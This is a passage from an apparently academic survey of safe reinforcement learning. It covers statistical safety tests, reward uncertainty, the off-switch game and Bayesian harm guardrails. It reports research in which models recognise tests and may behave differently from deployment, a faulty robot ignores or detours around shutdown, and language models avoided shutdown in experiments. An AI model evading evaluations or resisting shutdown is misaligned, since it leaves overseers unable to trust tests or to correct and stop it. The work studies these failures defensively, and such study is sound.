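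Prior knowledge can shorten the test. Suppose accidents happen only when a vase is on the counter, and one kitchen in 1,000 has one. Then 3,000 accident-free runs with a vase bound the accident rate in those kitchens at one in 1,000, and the overall rate at one in a million. But this works only if somebody has thought of the vase, knows how common vases are and can rule out every other kind of accident.

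### Testing many candidates

A test with $\delta = 0.05$ may pass an unsafe policy up to 5% of the time. If a designer tests 20 unsafe policies on separate data sets, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. The standard remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of tests. The insulin algorithm needed 28 bounds, one for each alternative and one for the starting policy, so it allowed each an error probability of about 0.18%. With Hoeffding's inequality, testing 20 candidates at 0.25% each takes only twice as much data as testing one at 5%.

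The correction assumes that the designer fixes the list of candidates in advance. If an engineer retrains a policy to fix its failures on the test data and then tests it again on the same data, the engineer is using the test data for training. The second result can look much better than the policy's true performance.

New data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes an algorithm that improves a policy repeatedly. If each of $k$ updates has an error probability of $\delta$, the chance of at least one bad update can reach $k\delta$, which is 60% for a year of monthly updates at 5%. A designer could keep the total within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving the allowance each time, but the tenth update would then need about 3.3 times as much data as a single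 test at 5%.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use past data to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a chosen limit $\alpha$. Suppose the coffee robot gives each trip a risk score and stays in the kitchen if the score exceeds a threshold. For 99 recorded trips, the designer can count how many breakages each threshold would have allowed. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the method picks the highest threshold for which the number of breakages plus one, divided by 100, is at most 0.05, so it allows at most four breakages. The added one accounts for a possible breakage on the next trip. The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are inaccurate, and for any distribution of trips, provided that a lower threshold never causes more breakages and the trips are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 trips was equally likely. The limit holds on average over possible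 data sets, so an unlucky data set can still produce a threshold that is too high.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, extend the method to choosing a policy. They start from a safe policy and an optimised one and cap the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. In the mug example, a cap of 3 lets the robot go right on at most 30% of trips. The estimated breakage rate is then 1.9% instead of 3.7%, which would meet a 2% limit if one ignores the statistical margin.

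Risk doesn't always rise with the cap, so the ordinary proof fails. Picking the least cautious policy that looks safe would also favour policies whose risk happens to look lower in the data than it is. The search therefore starts with the most cautious cap and raises it only while every cap tried so far has met the limit with an added margin. Prinster and colleagues prove a bound on expected loss for finite samples, provided that losses are bounded and that small changes in the data don't affect the result too much. The method also assumes a stationary environment, which responds to a given action in the future as it did in the past. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits improved performance because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

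### When the agent can recognise a test

All these bounds require the test data to resemble deployment. Three million trips past an empty counter do not bound breakages in kitchens with vases. Bounds that hold when the data shift need further assumptions, such as a set of explicit hypotheses about the world. A policy can also behave differently in deployment because it responds to signs of a test, even if the task is otherwise the same.

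Recent language models can often tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple linear classifier trained on the internal activations of six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts, with a score above 0.7 for each model.

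If a model can often tell tests from real conversations, the effect on a guarantee depends on how its behaviour differs between them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real conversations. The test underestimates the real rate by a factor of nine, and a larger test of the same kind won't correct this. A model that misbehaved only when there was no sign of a test could pass any number of recognisable tests.

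A model may recognise tests without behaving differently. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which does not establish whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. But they also cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats detecting a test and changing behaviour as separate questions, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

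Evaluators can also make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last few messages and having the tested model rewrite them. Li and colleagues found that the family of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like it seemed, even after they replaced nine messages. They recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is as a test alongside its results, especially in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested can reveal the test. Classifiers that use the model's activations avoid this problem, but outside evaluators rarely have access to the activations of commercial models.

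Off-policy evaluation is a partial solution. If the evaluator computes the new policy's action probabilities on recorded real requests, the policy receives the same inputs as it would in use, so the inputs may contain little that identifies them as a test. The records still can't reveal harm from actions that the old policy never took. Releasing the new policy to a small share of users would reveal such harm, but it would also expose those users to it, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would still take about three million uses.

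## Choosing and deferring when the reward function is uncertain

A statistical test measures harm with a function that somebody wrote, so in the insulin simulation, a user who forgot about high blood sugar got no protection against it. An agent can allow for such omissions by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one. It then assigns probabilities to several reward functions and needs a rule for choosing a policy when those functions favor different ones. It also needs a way to decide when to leave the choice to a person. Most methods for making these decisions assume that the agent knows how the world works and is uncertain only about what people want.

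### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a proxy reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that optimises the proxy as written may drive straight through it.

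Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights of the proxy and true rewards. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over $w^*$.

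Suppose Alice could have written either "avoid grass" or "prefer grass", and she wrote "avoid grass". If grass is truly bad, this proxy produces a route worth 3 and the other proxy produces a route worth 0. If grass is truly good, the values are reversed. With $\beta = 1$, Alice would write "avoid grass" with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or about 95%, if grass is bad, and about 5% if it is good. A robot that started with even odds is now about 95% sure that grass is bad. But the training map contains no lava, so Alice would be equally likely to write "avoid grass" whether lava is deadly or harmless, and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

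*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for the true reward can differ from the rewards the designer could have written. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments and treats the proxies as independent evidence about the true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find one reward that works in all of them.

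Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder experiments, the robot could not observe the terrain type and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one of these experiments, the designer fitted a proxy reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, so the value it gave to lava was arbitrary. The robot drew reward functions from the posterior and planned its route against the worst of them. It ran into lava much less often than a robot that maximised the proxy. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the robot that maximised the proxy. The robot that used the posterior had a harder inference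 to make, because the designer's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

The method cannot tell whether something unfamiliar is harmful, like lava, or valuable, like a pot of gold. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will therefore avoid the gold too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will have to ask the designer. The prior also has to include a reward function close to the true one. They consider a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue colour values. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of these values, probably none of them represents the true reward well.

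### Expected value, worst case and worst tail

Suppose the coffee robot can take a short route that involves pushing a vase aside (policy A) or a long route (policy B). Three reward functions fit everything its owner has told it:

| Reward function | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase doesn't matter | 0.6 | 12 | 6 |
| A scratch would be a nuisance | 0.3 | 10 | 6 |
| The vase is an heirloom | 0.1 | −20 | 6 |

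The expected value of A is $7.2 + 3 - 2 = 8.2$, against 6 for B, so a robot that maximises expected value pushes the vase. A robot that uses maximin compares the worst cases, −20 for A and 6 for B, and picks B.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages over the worst tail of the distribution. In the worst 20%, half of A's tail is at −20 and half is at 10, so its CVaR is −5 and B is also the better choice under CVaR. As the tail widens, the choice switches to A at about 63%. At 100%, CVaR equals expected value.

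Suppose we add a fourth reward function with probability 0.001, taken from the first function's probability. It heavily penalizes crossing a rug on the long route, so B scores −50, while A still scores 12. Standing still scores 0 under all four functions. Maximin now chooses to stand still, and would do so even if the fourth function's probability were one in a billion. CVaR over the worst 20% still picks B, with a score of 5.7. If the robot considers enough reward functions, at least one will give any particular action a very low score, so maximin tends to choose doing nothing. This is unsafe when doing nothing is harmful, as it is for a car stopped on a level crossing.

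Maximin is also sensitive to where each reward function puts its zero. Suppose one action scores 10 and 4 under two reward functions, and another scores 2 and 5. Maximin takes the first action, since its worst score is 4 and the other's is 2. Subtracting 2 from every score under the first reward function and 5 from every score under the second doesn't change how either function ranks the actions. But the first action now scores 8 and −1 and the second scores 0 and 0, so maximin takes the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to pick a reference point. Fixing the value of the starting state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. In their tests, the best reference point was the average features of the training behaviour, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to that in training.

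### Guarantees from demonstrations

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) handles uncertainty without assigning probabilities to reward functions. It considers every reward function under which an expert's policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most $\varepsilon$. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The paper proves that if an algorithm can solve ordinary Markov decision processes exactly in polynomial time (a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size), then another can find the policy with the best worst case over this set, also in polynomial time.

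The set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so the algorithm can't check them one by one. It proposes a solution, finds the reward function under which that solution does worst, adds that function as a constraint and tries again. A faster version has an error at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

For example, suppose an expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With $\varepsilon = 25$, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, because the expert gives up at most 20. An agent that imitates the expert takes the top route and may get only 70. The maximin agent takes the bottom route and gets 90 either way.

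Several experts can contribute demonstrations, even from different environments, and each expert narrows the set of possible reward functions. If the deployment environment has a feature that no expert encountered, the demonstrations don't constrain its weight, so a worst-case analysis assumes the feature is bad. The guarantee holds only if the expert is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and the list of features includes everything people care about.

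Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In their 2018 paper *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum draw reward functions from the posterior after some demonstrations. For each one, they calculate how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that reward function. These shortfalls give a high-confidence upper bound on, say, the 95th percentile of the shortfall. With 59 independent draws, the largest shortfall is such a bound at 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. In later work with Marek Petrik, they choose the policy that maximises a weighted mix of expected return and conditional value at risk (CVaR).

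The 95% covers only the sampling error from drawing reward functions from the posterior. If the prior or the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong, the posterior is wrong too, and drawing more reward functions won't correct it.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More demonstrations may not help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that common kinds of data leave the reward function ambiguous however much we collect. For example, suppose we assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. The same policies remain optimal, so we can't distinguish the two rewards by observing optimal behaviour. Whether an ambiguity matters depends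 on how the agent uses the reward. One that is harmless in the environment where people collected the data may cause harm if the dynamics are different.

Optimal behaviour also does not reveal the scale of a reward function. If we multiply the heirloom row of the table by five, A scores −100 and B scores 30. B still scores higher than A, so an owner who acts optimally behaves as before. But the expected values are now 0.2 for A and 8.4 for B, so the robot takes the long route. Occasional mistakes can reveal the scale, since people tend to err less when more is at stake, but only if the agent models those mistakes correctly.

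Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot supply that model. Suppose an owner always walks around the vase. She may value it and act rationally, she may want it broken and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preference and be following a habit. All three accounts predict every step she takes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they prove that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as the sensible one. An assumption about how people err has to come from elsewhere. Inverse reward design uses the formula with $\beta$, and Huang and colleagues use the limit $\varepsilon$.

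*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable instead of inferring the true reward. The method trains several value estimators and discounts an action when they disagree about it or when human ratings of it vary. In grid worlds, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed close to zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that the proxy reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest. If every annotator has overlooked the same problem, their ratings agree and the discount is small. Singha proves that the learning process converges to a unique solution, but not that the solution is safe.

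### The off-switch game

If the data don't determine what people want, the robot can ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action with value $U$ to a human. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, who knows $U$, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off, but can't act in its place as a mentor would.

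Deciding alone, the robot can get $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. If it waits, a rational human lets the action through only when $U$ is positive, so the result is $\max(U, 0)$ in every case. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0. It is strictly positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or do harm.

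Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth $7 - 6 = 1$. Deferring is worth 7, because the human blocks the harmful cases. If the human instead makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e$. This exceeds 1 as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 46%, so this robot has good reason to defer even to a rather unreliable human.

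A robot that is more confident its action is harmless has less reason to let a human stop it, whatever the true probability of harm. If it puts that probability at 1%, it values acting at 9.7 and deferring at $9.9 - 10.1e$, so it defers only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If its prior omits the harmful case, it values acting at 10 and deferring at $10(1-e)$, so it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else.

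Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\dot\pi^H$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit the action as $U$ rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the cost of being overruled at random. The first is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's decisions depend more strongly on $U$. Their example of a case where deferring loses is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli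 and colleagues, makes a related point, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises: when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders.

A designer can't fix overconfidence by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

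In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, which makes deferring worth 5.7. If the robot could disable the switch, investigate for itself and err only 5% of the time, doing so would be worth 6.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do this. The result also assumes the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as a difficult open problem in itself.

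### A sign error

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove this property.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and recommends an action. But in 10% of cases the robot's reward function has a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 or 54 for the risky action. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The outcome is therefore −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever the human does.

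Carey then allows the human to order a shutdown after the robot has set out on the risky path. The faulty robot ignores the order, because shutdown is worth 0 and continuing seems to be worth at least 2. The robot considers no possibility in which continuing is harmful, so the gain from deferring is zero.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This yields 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a detour around the place where the order takes effect, the faulty robot uses it. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the sound robot shut down as well, so it does no work. Another option is to give the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if the detour is slightly less rewarding than the direct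 path and fails if it is slightly more rewarding.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey objects that people need an off switch for when every other precaution has failed, including the care that went into the prior. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot first follow the human's suggestions for a while and test whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that a system that catches only some kinds of error remains incorrigible when it has a kind it doesn't catch.

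### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a robot with a correct model and a perfectly rational human may bypass the off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

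| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If it instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, and no other arrangement does as well. So even an assistant that fully shares the human's goals sometimes acts without asking her, because always asking would make no use of what it knows about the code.

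If the human knows everything the assistant knows, always deferring is optimal. Short of that, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which involves less asking. Allowing the assistant to send a few messages can also reduce deference. If it can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.

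Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational human and no penalty for asking for feedback. If there is a penalty, the robot asks only when the gain exceeds it. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), an agent of this kind shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: it can infer the human's values, it knows what the human has observed, it can carry out the shutdown, and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Garber's assistant does not meet all four, because it doesn't know what the human has observed.

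### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the objective, which removes the need for uncertainty about preferences, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

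The proof depends on the gaps between the weights. Suppose they are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, the first utility changes from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20. In return, the agent could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It therefore waits for approval before every action, whatever the human knows and however irrational the human is. This result isn't surprising, since the designer has weighted waiting above everything the agent could gain by acting without approval.

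An agent that learns the five utilities will get them slightly wrong. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in one step is at most a constant times the total error. With these weights, and if every irreversible effect lowers the utility that measures it by at least 0.5, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of about 0.003 keeps the probability of failure within 1% per step. But the error must stay this small for every possible history, including those unlike the training data. Carey's sign error would violate this condition if it occurred in the deference term. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate utilities is the remaining problem.

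The theorem for longer tasks has a stricter condition, that each safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. This condition and the required gaps between the weights can both hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. A reward one step away then counts for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one, but designers usually want an agent that plans further ahead.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either, since an obedient agent can do harm if nobody stops it. To show that people benefit on average from a single decision, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever stopping has the higher expected value, given what the human knows, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. Over several steps, the proof also requires the task utility on safe histories to be at least the largest value any single step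 can have, a condition few tasks would meet.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce agents' performance, and that whether they are worth using depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

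Thorstad points out that continuing the maths problems would have harmed nobody. The models had been told to finish and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. An agent in the off-switch game would have no reason to defer in that situation either, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond if they had evidence that continuing was harmful.

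## Bounding the probability of harm with Bayesian theories of the world

An agent that defers to people still has to forecast what its actions will do, or it won't know when to ask. Most methods for handling uncertain rewards assume the agent can already do this. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead assume that nobody knows how the world works and that several theories fit the data. They look for an upper bound on the probability of harm that a guardrail could calculate before each action. A guardrail is a run-time check that rejects an action if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A probabilistic shield is similar, but it calculates the risk from a model that people already trust.

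### A committee of theorists

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose a committee of ten advises a coffee robot that is about to slide a vase along the counter. Nine members put the chance of breaking it at 0.1%. The tenth thinks the vase has a hairline crack and puts the chance at 50%. The average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% lets the robot go ahead, even though the true risk is five times the limit if the tenth member is right.

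Averaging the forecasts of harm from ten equally plausible theories works well over many cases, since any one theory is correct in only about a tenth of them. But the average does not limit the risk in a particular case. The highest forecast does, because the correct theory's forecast is one of the ten. With a large set of theories, however, at least one will predict disaster for any action, so a robot that relies on the highest forecast would never act. Maximin has the same problem with reward functions. A useful bound has to exclude the theories that the data have made implausible while keeping the correct one.

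Formally, a theory $\tau$ gives probabilities for the observations and, for each situation and proposed action $x$, a probability of harm. Harm is an event $H$, with $H=1$ if it happens. The theories must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered. The true theory $\tau^*$ must also have positive prior probability, which is called the realizability assumption.

### Independent data

The simpler theorem assumes that the observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ are independent draws from one distribution, and that no two theories describe the same distribution. The posterior probability of the true theory then converges to 1. Write $Z_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ observations, and $h_\tau(x)$ for the probability of harm from action $x$ that theory $\tau$ forecasts after seeing them. The guardrail looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, by maximising the product of the two:

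$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; h_\tau(x)\, P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t})$$

Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some time $N$ onwards,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$$

The proof relies on the true theory eventually becoming more probable than any other. After that, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and predicted risk only if it predicts a higher risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 60% and predicts a 2% risk of harm, while another has a posterior of 30% and predicts a 10% risk. The products are 0.012 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the second theory's 10%, which is above the true risk.

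The bound can fail badly before time $N$. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 5% and a harm forecast of 50%, so the product of the two is 0.025. A rival theory with a posterior of 95% and a forecast of 3% has a larger product, 0.0285, so the guardrail uses the rival's forecast and reports a 3% risk. The theorem guarantees that $N$ exists, but the agent cannot tell whether time $N$ has passed.

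How long the true theory takes to overtake a rival depends on how different the two theories are. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to the rival's rises on average by the KL divergence of the true theory from the rival. Suppose the robot spills coffee on 10% of its trips and a rival theory puts the rate at 5%. The divergence is about 0.021 nats per trip, so if the rival started out 1,000 times more probable, the two theories typically become equally probable after about 330 trips.

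### When the agent's choices shape the data

A learning agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its actions, which depend on its earlier observations. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one, so Bengio and colleagues rely on the weaker fact that the true theory's posterior probability rarely falls very far.

They prove that the inverse of that posterior, $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})$, is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its present value. For example, suppose the true theory and one rival are equally probable, so $W = 2$. The next cup arrives unspilled with probability 80% under the true theory and 50% under the rival. If it does, the true theory's posterior rises to $0.8/1.3$ and $W$ falls to 1.625. If it doesn't, the posterior drops to $0.2/0.7$ and $W$ rises to 3.5. The expected next value of $W$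 is $0.8 \times 1.625 + 0.2 \times 3.5 = 2$, the same as its present value.

The same cancellation happens in general. After an observation $z$,

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_j P(\tau_j \mid Z_{1:t})\, P_{\tau_j}(z \mid Z_{1:t})}{P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})\, P_{\tau^*}(z \mid Z_{1:t})}$$

Taking the expectation under the truth multiplies each term by $P_{\tau^*}(z \mid Z_{1:t})$, which cancels that factor in the denominator. The remaining terms sum to at most $W_t$.

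Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that $W$ ever grows large. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose price never rises in expectation. If a buyer could wait for the price to multiply by 20 and succeed more than one time in 20, buying the share would be profitable on average, which contradicts the assumption. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This guarantee covers all times at once, so the chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of checks, the way it did when a designer repeated a statistical test.

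The limit is also close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives a warning light a 5% chance of coming on at the start, a rival theory gives it a 100% chance, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the light comes on, the odds of the true theory against its rival fall to a twentieth of what they were, and no later observation can restore them.

### The plausible set

To get a bound on harm, number the theories from the most to the least probable and keep theory $\tau_n$ if

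$$P(\tau_n \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid Z_{1:t})$$

Here $\alpha$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Each theory must hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the running total down to and including itself. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3% |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 20% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 90% |

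With $\alpha = 0.1$ the set contains A and B, and the highest forecast in it is 3%. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it also contains C, and the highest forecast is 20%. With $\alpha = 0.03$ it contains all four, and the highest forecast is 90%.

The theorem states that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk of every proposed action at every time is no higher than the highest forecast from any theory in the set. The running total of posteriors never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior stays above $\alpha$ at all times, so the set always includes the true theory.

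The condition on $\alpha$ is demanding. With 1,024 equally probable theories, each has a prior of about 0.00098. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must then be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to keep consulting a theory until its posterior falls below roughly one in 20,000. If the robot spills 10% of the time, the guardrail would keep consulting a theory that puts the rate at 5% for about 480 trips, assuming it has the same prior as the true theory. If theories take 100 bits to specify and are equally probable, $\alpha$ has to be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$. When the priors differ, the designer also has to guess a lower limit for the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

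Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that does not require the plausible set. It takes the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm forecast, and divides it by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. With the same 1,024 theories, this multiplies the product by 20,480. A single theory with a posterior of 0.01% that forecasts certain harm would then give a bound of 2.05, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The plausible set gives much tighter bounds, but it is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

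### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Theirs had ten arms, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten bits determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists was a theory.

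The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a fixed threshold. The threshold was the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. If the threshold were 4, pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 would cause an explosion half the time, an arm with an average of 3 about 16% of the time, and an arm with an average of 2 about 2% of the time.

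Each episode lasted at most 25 steps. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, and the guardrail removed any arm whose estimated risk exceeded a limit $C$. If it removed all ten arms, the episode ended. Four guardrails each ran for 10,000 episodes. One "cheated" by using the hidden list, and another averaged the risk over all theories. The third used the theorem for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, and the fourth used the plausible set.

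The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. Taking this risk raised the reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ the agent died early so often that the reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

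The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 1024\alpha$, so it is informative only at the cautious end, where $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. In a separate test, with an agent that chose arms at random, the bound held far more often than the theorem required when $\alpha$ was large, but it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

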